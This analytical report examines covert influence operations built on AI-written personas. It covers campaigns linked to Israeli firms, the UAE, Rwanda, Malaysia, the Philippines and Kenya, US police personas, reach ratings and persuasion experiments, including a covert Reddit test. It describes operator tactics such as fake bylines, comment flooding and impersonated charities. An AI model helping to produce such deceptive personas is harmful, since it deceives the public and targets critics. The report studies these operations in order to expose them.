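The operators also invented both sides of an argument. One website claimed to help Muslims choose candidates and listed members of La France Insoumise as sympathetic to religious law. A second website, in the name of a banned Islamist group, praised the project, and a third, in the name of a fictitious Catholic association, warned the public about it. Viginum thought the operators probably hoped to draw real people into the argument.

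Much of the work was careless:

- Someone uploaded a screenshot of the site administrator's own desktop, with the date in a format that is unusual in France.
- A page attacking the Marseille candidate misspelt his name in its email and social media addresses.
- On 6 March, at least 21 fake accounts posted an identical link under another candidate's post between 00:01 and 00:02.
- About 500 Facebook pages liked the first post on Sophie's page on the day it appeared. Many were supposed beauty pages with no followers.

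Somebody also put up leaflets in Marseille with a code that led to Sophie's blog, and Viginum worked out where five of them were. The operation received little attention online before the vote.

Viginum found a TikTok account located in Israel and Hebrew characters in one site's metadata. Some accounts shared posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israeli organisation. Technical evidence then led the agency to BlackCore, an Israeli company that it considers probably responsible, although it could not establish the operators' exact role. L'Orient Today reports that Viginum also suspects BlackCore of interfering in elections in New York City and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo.

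BlackCore advertised itself to governments and political campaigns as a company "built for the modern era of information warfare". It removed its online presence after Reuters asked about it, and it has not responded to requests for comment. Reuters could not find it in Israel's company records, according to The Jerusalem Post. French intelligence agencies are investigating who commissioned the campaign, and France's prime minister said France has asked Israel for help, according to TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections*. The client has not been identified, and the evidence so far points to an Israeli firm, not to the Israeli state.

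### The campaign against Qatar and Muslim migrants

The other campaign was far larger. *Manufacturing the Great Replacement*, by Jones and Dsouza, documents three years of covert advertising that began in October 2023. The "Great Replacement" is a conspiracy theory in which a hidden elite is replacing white Europeans with non-white, mostly Muslim migrants. The campaign cast Qatar, which was then mediating between Israel and Hamas, as the elite, a role that antisemitic versions of the theory give to Jews.

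The operators used dozens of small brands, such as "Qatarsis" and "Doha Dirt", each with its own logo and social media accounts, which made it seem that many separate groups had formed spontaneously. A fictitious front organisation, "One Peace Global", sponsored billboards in Lebanon. Jones and Dsouza mostly describe advertising by invented groups rather than conversation by invented individuals. The campaign is therefore a covert influence operation but a weak example of AI personas.

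When Jones and Dsouza first exposed the campaign in July 2024, they conservatively estimated that its Facebook advertisements had cost up to $270,000 (Al-Monitor, 2024). Meta's own records show a cost of more than $1.2 million. Some pages led to a marketing company in Vietnam, which the researchers took to be a proxy. Meta blocked links to the campaign's websites, but Jones (2026) writes in *Revealed* that the advertisements continued for two more years and that both Meta and Google took money for them.

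YAC News' *Covert campaign traced to Israel pushed the far right's "Great Replacement" myth* (2026) gives the latest totals as 533 million exposures in 30 countries, at a cost of $5 million to $11 million, or one to two cents per exposure. The exposure total is the sum of advertisement impressions, estimated reach and video views, so it counts many people more than once.

The same article lists clues to the operators' location. Production files showed work from Sunday to Thursday, during daytime hours in Israel's time zone. This pattern proves little on its own, because several Arab countries share that working week and time zone. But the files also had Hebrew folder names, and a Wikipedia editing session connected to the campaign exposed an Israeli IP address. Nangle and Epstein (2026), in *The tip of the iceberg*, report that Jones and Dsouza attribute the campaign, with moderate to high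 confidence, to operators in Israel.

That finding concerns where the operators were, and the client remains unknown. Jones and Dsouza note that when the advertisements began, Israeli influence specialists were planning an operation to smear Qatar to put pressure on Hamas over the hostages. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the advertisements and the planned smear were the same operation or that a government paid for either.

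Israeli companies may also supply personas to governments elsewhere. S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, the surveillance vendor whose files contained more than 255 synthetic accounts, was apparently an Israeli-Singaporean firm building systems for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. Anthropic found that the user had Claude write posts in four languages for both supporters and opponents of Iran's government. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

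### The UAE and the United Nations

The UAE operation that Anthropic exposed in September 2026 went beyond social media. Its user ran Claude on a private platform under the name "Deadshot", with standing instructions to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The Brotherhood is an Islamist movement that the UAE regards as a terrorist organisation. Deadshot was an internal tool, and the operation's public personas were roughly 300 fake influencers in a network that the user funded. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset".

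On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted almost identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, blaming Sudan's branch of the Brotherhood for instability in the region. Other parts of the operation reached far fewer people. The user compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. The user also compiled files on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

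The most ambitious part was the impersonation of real organisations. The user created a charity that copied the identity of a Swiss organisation and issued human rights reports in its name. The user also took the identity of a Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two people to give at the Council's 62nd session. Neither speech was to mention the UAE, so diplomats would have heard what sounded like independent local witnesses.

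The two speakers were apparently real people, unlike Manuel Godsin, who was an AI persona. The deception was about who had written their words and which organisation they represented.

Anthropic contradicts itself about whether the testimony was delivered. In its overview of trends, it refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. It is safer to conclude only that the user prepared the speeches. Anthropic did not name the two speakers, so outsiders can't easily check the Council's records. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because it ran on several platforms, and said a higher rating would need evidence of wide public attention or an effect on policy.

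The published evidence of state direction is also incomplete. Anthropic links the operation to UAE officials partly because the instruction file lists them as recipients, but a contractor can address work to officials who never asked for it. Anthropic did not publish enough of its other evidence for outsiders to judge the link, and its account includes no response from the UAE.

### Should democracies use these methods?

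Supporters of American operations argue mainly that they are necessary. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, which often does research for the US military, told The Intercept that China and Russia already run AI-enabled campaigns on a large scale and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Yayboke argues that the best defence is a good offence, and does not think the United States has to "play fair" with foreign targets. But Yayboke would forbid domestic use and any content that encourages harm to civilians, and would keep people in control at several points.

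Critics reply that the United States would be doing what it warns others against. In September 2023, eleven months after SOCOM added deepfakes to its list, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned about the growing threat from synthetic media. Daniel Byman, a Georgetown professor who advised the State Department, pointed to a conflict between branches of government that need the public to believe officials tell the truth and others whose job is to deceive people. He feared the country would look hypocritical and Americans would trust their own government less. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, expected American use to embolden other militaries.

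Khlaaf's prediction is difficult to test, because Russia, China and Iran were using false identities long before SOCOM wrote its lists. The damage to credibility is easier to show, because the Pentagon thought the 2022 exposure serious enough to review its methods. The exposed network had gained almost no audience to offset that damage. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, expected AI to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", partly because staff who know little about a country may rely on a model that produces the answers they want.

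How worrying military deception is depends largely on whom it targets. Andrew Lohn, formerly of the National Security Council, said he would not be very concerned if enemy soldiers were misled about the day of a raid. Armies have long used that kind of deception, and it ends with the battle. Fake citizens who argue about vaccines or elections deceive civilians, sometimes in friendly countries, and their posts can spread back to the United States.

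Rival campaigns may justify faster monitoring, better translation and more messages, but an openly American outlet could use all of those. To argue that personas are necessary, supporters would still need to show that invented people achieve something a named source cannot. The Pentagon's record provides little evidence of this, since its fake accounts reached almost nobody and its later websites got tens of millions of views by paying for advertisements. Personas may be more useful for entering closed groups and collecting information, which is their stated purpose in the 2024 list.

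## How do governments use AI personas on their own populations?

Governments and their supporters have used AI personas at home to praise leaders and crowd out criticism, and some American police forces have bought them to talk with suspects. The best evidence that a state was responsible comes from Iran and China. In Iran, a state propaganda office ran the Manjanegh content factory. In China, a police-linked ChatGPT user's reports covered campaigns against what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) calls "domestic and foreign adversaries".

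Elsewhere, investigators have usually found a marketing firm or a group of pro-government commenters, but no order or payment from the government. The next four cases, from Rwanda, Malaysia, the Philippines and Kenya, are ordered by how likely a government role seems, starting with the most likely. The differences between them are small, and none meets the standard for calling an operation state-directed. The American police personas come after them because their main purpose is to investigate suspects, not to persuade the public.

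### Rwanda

In May 2024 Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, published "Rwanda Classified", an investigation into President Paul Kagame's government. It covered the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali and identified Rwandan soldiers killed in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Rwanda denied supporting a rebel group. Many hostile posts about the investigation soon appeared on X. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) attributed many of them to a coordinated pro-Kagame network that used AI.

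The network had at least 464 accounts and produced more than 650,000 posts, an average of about 1,400 each. According to Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, these accounts wrote 44 per cent of the tweets with the hashtag #RwandaClassified in the days after publication. Morgan Wack thought the aim was to discredit the investigation and make its findings harder to find, which can work even if nobody believes the posts.

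OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes ChatGPT users who, ahead of Rwanda's election, generated comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda praising the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front. One of their main hashtags was #ToraKagame24, or "vote Kagame". Their hashtags sometimes reached the top ten trends in Rwanda, although other accounts were using them too. Africa Confidential reported that the campaign targeted people in the region and in Europe as well as Rwandans, so it was only partly domestic. President Kagame was certain to win, so the operators were probably not mainly trying to gain votes.

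The sources differ on who was responsible. Hervada links the network to "the Kagame regime", while OpenAI linked the ChatGPT accounts only to "individuals in Rwanda". Most of the published clues, such as a chatbot's opening words left at the top of a post, are signs of AI use and coordination and do not identify who employed whoever ran the accounts.

The network's persistence is better evidence of organised backing. Many accounts had been active since January 2024, before the investigation came out. In February 2025, months after OpenAI's bans, the network was still using AI and had begun demanding sanctions against Congo. One account posted 40 tweets about this in 11 minutes, under a photograph of an Algerian actress with her face altered. Volunteers could have kept this up for a year, but a paid or officially organised team seems more likely. The network was aligned with the state, and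 a closer link is plausible but unproven.

### Malaysia

Anthropic traced the Malaysian platform with about a thousand fake X accounts to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. The operators had loaded the platform with census data, election results and millions of voter records, which they used to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and to target divisions over race, religion and royalty.

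The platform's fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", published rewritten Malaysian journalism under invented bylines. It also ran articles from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed. The operators fabricated intelligence dossiers containing accusations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, for which Claude could find no support.

Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Each of the roughly one thousand accounts would have had to supply about a thousand views, so the request was to inflate the view count rather than reach more people. Anthropic does not say who made it. A customer may have wanted the prime minister to look popular, or the company running the accounts may have been preparing a demonstration.

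The operators also tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they succeeded. Because they wanted government business, they might have promoted the prime minister without being asked, which would explain the million views without implicating the government.

BBS denied taking part in, knowing about or approving the operation, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association and the Barisan Nasional coalition called for a joint investigation.

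The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, which the operators had approached for a contract, is looking into the matter. A full inquiry would therefore have to examine the commission's own dealings with them. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reports that the government said in mid-November it had asked Anthropic for information. A few days later, the commission was still waiting for a response and had made no progress, according to Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026). A reply may not settle who paid, since Anthropic's report does not identify a customer.

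### The Philippines

The Philippine campaign supported President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos and attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte, whom some comments called "Princess Fiona". OpenAI linked the campaign to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company. It named the campaign "High Five" after its five TikTok channels, its emojis and its cheerful tone.

The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The operation's five TikTok channels posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other accounts posted the comments under them. These accounts had posted no videos, followed nobody and had at most ten followers. On Facebook, accounts with no friends commented on news stories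 from mainstream outlets.

These personas had almost no biography and hardly needed one, since few people look up the author of a ten-word comment. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to inundate the comment sections on Facebook, but they had little success. Under one story from the broadcaster ABS-CBN, the operation generated several hundred of some 23,000 comments, a few per cent at most. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million. OpenAI warned that the mass of fake comments made all these figures unreliable.

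Comm&Sense's users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign. OpenAI thought these were probably for a current client as well as future ones, but did not name the client. The client could have been a government office, a party, a wealthy supporter or an allied candidate. Unlike the Malaysian operators, the firm is not known to have approached a public body about this work. The Makati-based company had not replied to questions when Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* appeared.

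That August, while a congressional committee was examining its budget, the Presidential Communications Office denied paying "reactors" and "vloggers" to defend Marcos (Amor, 2025, *PCO denies paying 'reactors, vloggers' to defend Marcos on social media*). This was the closest thing to an official answer, but reactors and vloggers are real people with audiences, so the denial does not settle whether anyone in government paid for invented commenters.

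### Kenya

In Kenya, researchers have found two pro-government campaigns but no proof that the government commissioned either. The earlier one began in June 2024, during mass protests against a bill to raise taxes. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a network on X that supported President William Ruto and accused the protesters of taking Russian money. On 28 June, more than 450 accounts engaged with #RutoOurPresident in under five hours.

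Many of these accounts probably belonged to real people. At least 29 seemed to have worked with or used Twiva, a marketing firm that hires influencers, and some had advertised a supermarket chain or a brand of flour. Twiva did not respond to DFRLab. More than 40 other accounts were new. Most had no profile picture, but a few had faces that were probably AI-generated. The network also illustrated its accusations with AI-generated pictures of protesters waving Russian flags and of same-sex couples kissing at the marches. Hashtags against the government still drew far more engagement.

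A Kenyan operator used Claude to write posts in batches of 50. The posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic found the operator after OpenAI reported that someone it had banned was trying to use ChatGPT again.

Anthropic considered the Kenyan campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but could not identify the organisation behind it and found no evidence of government involvement. It rated the campaign Category One because the posts had not spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers. Agencies in Kenya already paid influencers to push messages, and AI mainly makes those messages cheaper to write.

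### Police personas in the United States

When a police force signs a contract for AI personas, the contract identifies the customer. In 2025 the news site 404 Media, publishing with *Wired*, used public records to describe Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. The software looks for possible suspects on social media and then talks to them through AI personas. *AI Big Brother is watching and conversing with you* notes that the suspects do not learn they are talking to a machine.

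Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes several of Massive Blue's AI personas. "Jason" is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old boy, the only child of a family from Ecuador, and is meant to attract child traffickers. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Michigan whose parents came from Yemen, and who speaks a Yemeni dialect of Arabic and uses the encrypted messaging app Signal. The company's documents also include a "college protestor", an "external recruiter for protests" and a "radicalized" 36-year-old divorcee who enjoys baking and activism. These descriptions show what Massive Blue offered, but they don't prove that police used the protest personas on anyone.

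Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract that, according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI personas go undercover for cops online*, covered round-the-clock social media monitoring and up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation. That is at least $7,200 per persona, including the monitoring. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for the contract from a grant meant for preventing human trafficking. Criminal Legal News puts the total at nearly $500,000 and does not explain the difference.

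No known arrests have followed. The county sheriff's office said it had made none after six months of use, although it was pursuing a lead in an arson case. Six months is short for a trafficking investigation, and other forces may have kept their results secret. Massive Blue would not name its police customers or say how many arrests it had helped them make, arguing that disclosure could put investigations and victims at risk.

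County officials could not find out much more. When Kevin Cavanaugh, an elected supervisor who helped oversee the county's spending, asked about the programme, the chief deputy replied that the details were "essentially trade secrets".

### Where investigation turns into persuasion

Undercover policing and covert persuasion both depend on a false identity, but they normally differ in these ways:

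| | Undercover investigation | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A suspect or a suspected criminal group | Voters, or anyone following a subject |
| Aim | Evidence of a crime | A change of opinion, or the appearance of support |
| What the persona needs | The trust of a few people | Many posts that look independent |
| How the deception comes to light | The defence may learn of it in court | Outsiders have to expose it |

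The distinction is less clear when the target is a political group. A persona that claims to recruit for protests has to encourage people to protest, or nobody will believe it. Peaceful protest is legal, so the persona influences what the group does even though there may be no crime to investigate. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told 404 Media that he was not worried about college protesters, and asked whether the tool was effective at anything besides violating their right to free speech.

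Persuasion can also undermine an ordinary criminal case if it amounts to entrapment, which in American law means that the police induced someone to commit a crime that the person was not already inclined to commit. A human officer has limited time for a reluctant suspect, but software can keep up a friendly conversation for months at little cost. A court would need the complete conversation to judge whether the persuasion went too far. Criminal Legal News questions whether the logs are protected against tampering and whether detectives could leave parts out. It also raises the concern that police could hide AI's role in producing a lead, as a Florida force once hid its use of a device for tracking mobile phones.

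Influence operations can also gather information about people. The MEK-aligned operation used its conversations to compile profiles of people in Iran, and the Malaysian platform held voter records alongside its fake accounts. A government with both kinds of tool could use the same personas to argue with its critics and identify them.

### Why is domestic use hard to document?

Hired agencies hide their clients in domestic operations, as they do in foreign ones. In Kenya, an agency can pay influencers who never learn who the client is. Anthropic notes that such arrangements give clients plausible deniability. These arrangements also let an agency act on its own initiative in the hope of being paid later.

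Party money makes it harder to tell whether a campaign is a state operation. A president is usually both head of the government and leader of a party, and the same social media post can serve both roles. The Rwandan network campaigned for the ruling party and also defended the state's policy in Congo. If a ministry pays for a campaign, a parliament or an auditor may find the expense, as Philippine legislators tried to do. If a party supporter gives the money to a marketing firm instead, there may be no public record, and the campaign would be the party's operation rather than the state's, even if the president benefited equally.

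A party's supporters may produce fake news without instructions from the party. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or funded a man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news in its favour.

Domestic operators are also harder to detect than foreign ones. Investigators often find foreign operations through a mistranslated phrase, a VPN or activity during another country's working hours. A Filipino who writes Taglish comments from Makati gives none of these signs. Many official investigators, such as France's Viginum, look only for foreign interference, and a government has little reason to search for its own campaigns.

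That leaves journalists and researchers, who can face serious danger at home. Ntwali died in a suspicious car accident, and his colleague Samuel Baker Byansi, who continued the work from exile, has been attacked online daily for years. The DFRLab article on Kenya appeared under a pen name for safety. American companies and research groups were able to expose all the Rwandan, Malaysian, Philippine and Kenyan campaigns described here because the operators used American chatbots or posted on X. A government whose contractors used a local model and a local messaging service would be much less likely to appear in their reports.

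Public-records laws help in some democracies, and they are the main reason anyone outside the police knows about Overwatch. But they do not always work. The journalist Jason Koebler asked Pinal County for training materials and presentations about the product, and the request's public page, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, lists it as "Rejected".

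## Do these personas reach and persuade anyone?

Most of the AI personas that investigators have exposed reached very few people. Those that did better usually reached people through a newspaper, a radio station or an account that already had followers. Even a large audience doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. In experiments, AI-written articles and conversations shift the views of people who pay attention to them, but the companies' 2026 reports don't measure changes in opinion. A persona can also do harm without persuading anyone, for example by hounding a dissident into silence.

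### How far did the 2026 operations spread?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic rated 16 operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the two ratings from October.

| Category | Operation | Rated by | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Dark Clark, the Russian front in Latin America | OpenAI, via Johnson | Fact-checks and official denials |
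| Four | Bogus Bylines, Iran's invented journalists | OpenAI, via Johnson | Articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Four | The Russian-run radio operation in Bangui | Anthropic | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Four (low end) | No Bell, the "Dr Godsin" articles | OpenAI | Articles on African news sites |
| Four (low end) | Trolling Stone, in Argentina | OpenAI | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| Three (top end) | Fish Food, linked to Russia's Rybar network | OpenAI | Wide spread on social media |
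| Three | The three Iranian institutions | Anthropic | Sympathetic channels on several platforms |
| Three | Fake news for Bangladesh's Awami League | Anthropic | Matching videos on several platforms |
| Three | The UAE-directed operation | Anthropic | Activity on several platforms |
| Three (low end) | The International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Some signs of a real audience |
| Two | The French advertising agency | Anthropic | No spread beyond its own sites and accounts |
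| Two | The Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | No breakout to real communities |
| Two | The MEK-aligned operation | Anthropic | Spread through its own media |
| One | Data Center Bandwagon, from China | OpenAI | No meaningful breakout |
| One | Tech and Tariffs, from China | OpenAI | One platform, little or no engagement |
| One | The Kenyan tweets | Anthropic | One platform, fake accounts and local influencers |

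The companies did not rate the Chinese police-linked operations or the Russian state-media staff who used Claude.

Ten of the 16 operations reached Category Three or higher, while none of the five in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, rose above Category Two. This is weak evidence that operations are getting better at finding an audience, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Johnson writes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category Two, but six of the eight it rated in 2026 did.

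Some of Anthropic's ratings also look too high. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi, Iranian and Emirati operations mainly on the number of platforms they used. The Bangladeshi operation is a Category Two by Nimmo's definition, and the other two may be as well. If all three belong in Category Two, only seven of the 16 operations reached Category Three.

In all four Category Four cases, a news outlet carried the operators' material. Anthropic found that genuine reach was widest when state media distributed the material by radio and television. But publication did not guarantee readers. According to Johnson, the Iranian operation's articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

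Dark Clark's higher rating is probably due more to its forgeries than to Mia Clark, its invented director. In March, Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In May, during protests in Bolivia, they released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Bolivia's government denied it.

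A denial shows that officials noticed a rumour and thought it worth answering, but not how many people believed it. A government facing protests has good reason to respond quickly to a rumour about water. A denial is a weaker form of amplification than Nimmo's example of Category Five, in which Jeremy Corbyn publicised an operation's documents because he thought they helped his case.

### The account matters more than the text

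The most direct evidence about what limits reach comes from "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a content farm linked to Rybar. One of its ChatGPT users generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. Views ranged from 57 for a tweet from an account with 827 followers to over 150,000 for one from an account with more than 600,000 followers.

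The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got at least 2,600 times as many views. Much of the gap in views therefore comes from follower numbers, though the tweets also differed in wording. The same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so AI writing does not bring an audience by itself. The batch contained no human-written tweets, so it can't show whether a human writer would have done better.

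A Chinese police-linked unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, by its own tally in one of the reports that ChatGPT edited. According to OpenAI, fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. Genuine interest was probably even rarer, because staff have little reason to understate their success to superiors and the unit's own accounts may have supplied some of the shares.

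The campaign against Sanae Takaichi did even worse. Its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The unit reported that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with distribution, their main challenge, according to KQED. The Iranian journalist personas are a partial exception, because better-written messages to editors helped their operators reach those editors' existing audiences.

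### Has AI improved the content?

In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues forecast that AI would make propaganda more convincing as well as more plentiful. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) checked this against nine documented operations in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika. They found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale, but that the content remained low in quality and its organic reach limited. They called the earlier expectations "largely overstated".

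Many of the documented mistakes are basic. Operators used profile pictures that still had an image generator's watermark, and video presenters whose lips did not match their words. A Chinese network called Falsos Amigos republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN and hid their source, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

High view counts are harder to interpret. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. It had made more than 4,500 videos by 2023, so they averaged at most about 27,000 views each. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy nevertheless judged that the network had failed to gain organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. That is a reasonable sign of an inactive audience, but people can watch a video without commenting. Outsiders can't tell real views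 from bought ones without YouTube's internal data.

Viginum, the French agency, reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites and one of the nine operations, had achieved very high visibility, whereas Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe minimal engagement with its posts. Both can be right if a story gets little engagement on the operation's own accounts and then spreads after other people pick it up.

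Graphika sells monitoring of online threats, so it had no obvious commercial reason to play down this threat. But the operations that researchers document most thoroughly may be the careless ones, and better ones have appeared since. The invented Iranian journalists got past editors at about a dozen outlets. In October 2026, DiResta accepted in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise the quality of foreign campaigns as well as their quantity. It was still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

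### What have experiments found about persuasion?

To measure persuasion, researchers have to compare people who saw a message with similar people who did not. Takedown reports cannot provide this comparison, so most of the evidence comes from survey experiments.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues published an early one, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, in 2024. They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model released in 2020, write new articles making the same claims. They then surveyed 8,221 American adults:

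| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's version | 43.5% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original articles. Most of that gap disappeared when a person first removed the GPT-3 articles that failed to make the intended claim. Some of the claims were obscure, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Readers had few existing views about them, which makes it easier to produce a large effect.

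*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real operation, DC Weekly, the site with the invented reporter Jessica Devlin. The site began rewriting articles with AI in September 2023. Its daily output then more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from before and after the change to 880 American adults, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The study had no comparison site that didn't use AI, so something else that changed that September could explain part of the increase in output.

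Conversation may persuade better than an article. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. These were the main results:

- *Size.* The most persuasive set-up moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start.
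- *Format.* A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.
- *Duration.* Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.
- *Training and instructions.* Extra training in persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing the instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. The best instruction was to supply plenty of information.
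- *Personal tailoring.* Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point.
- *Accuracy.* The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The company GoLaxy advertised profiles of each target as a way to write better messages. The result on tailoring suggests that an operator would gain more from a persistent persona that presents many facts, real or invented, than from a profile of the target's personality. Such profiles could still help an operator decide whom to approach.

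AI persuasion has smaller effects when people have already made up their minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, ran an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were closer to ten points.

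### The covert test on Reddit

None of the survey experiments tested a persona in ordinary life, on people who thought they were talking to a human. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such a test without asking permission. From late 2024 to early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum that supplied the threads for Olejnik's experiment. Users who start a discussion there can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

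The accounts' personas included a male victim of rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. This tailoring again made almost no difference. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that tailored comments earned deltas about 18 per cent of the time, untailored ones 17 per cent and human comments about 3 per cent.

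The users had not agreed to take part, and the forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

The sixfold advantage over humans is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers did not assign human and AI comments to discussions at random, and the human average includes casual and late replies. People who post on the forum have also asked for counterarguments, unlike someone reading the news on Facebook. A user may award a delta for one good point without a lasting change of opinion. Because the accounts lied about who they were, the test can't separate the model's skill in arguing from the sympathy that a supposed rape victim receives.

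Even so, the test is useful evidence about deception. The accounts took part in ordinary discussions for months, and the moderators learned that the accounts were run by AI only when the researchers told them.

### Why do laboratory effects shrink outside?

Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to read an article or finish a conversation, usually for pay, but an operator has to get a stranger's attention first. Suppose 5 per cent of the people contacted by personas stay for a full conversation, and those people shift by 10 points. If 40 per cent of the shift lasts a month, the average change after a month across everyone contacted is 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The 5 per cent figure is invented for this example, and a persona introduced through a mutual friend might keep a much larger share.

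The audience may also already agree with the personas. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. China's data-centre personas were expressing a view that was already widespread, so they had fewer people left to persuade. If opposition rises further, nobody could attribute the increase to a Category One campaign.

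Other messages compete with the operator's, and platforms may remove an account before a conversation has any effect. A participant's answer on a 100-point scale also has no consequences for them, whereas voting differently or giving up a long-held loyalty does.

Real personas could be more persuasive than the laboratory ones. An operator can talk to the same person for months and imitate someone the target trusts, as the MEK-aligned operation did. Operators can also now rent much more capable models than those in the experiments, the newest of which date from early 2025. No published experiment has combined a current model, a false human identity and months of contact, and an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse one.

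### Harm without a large audience

The Chinese police-linked operations aimed many of their personas at individual critics. The operations' own reports described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not confirm these claims but wrote that they "should not be taken lightly" because physical and psychological harassment accompanied the online posts. In one reported case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, took photos, and circulated them online as if members of the public had made the posters.

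The results were mixed where outsiders could check. At the end of November 2025, the accounts of Li Ying, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan user whom the unit had targeted were all still active, although X had restricted Hui's. These three are well known enough for investigators to look up, but investigators would find little evidence if a less prominent critic stopped posting after a week of threats.

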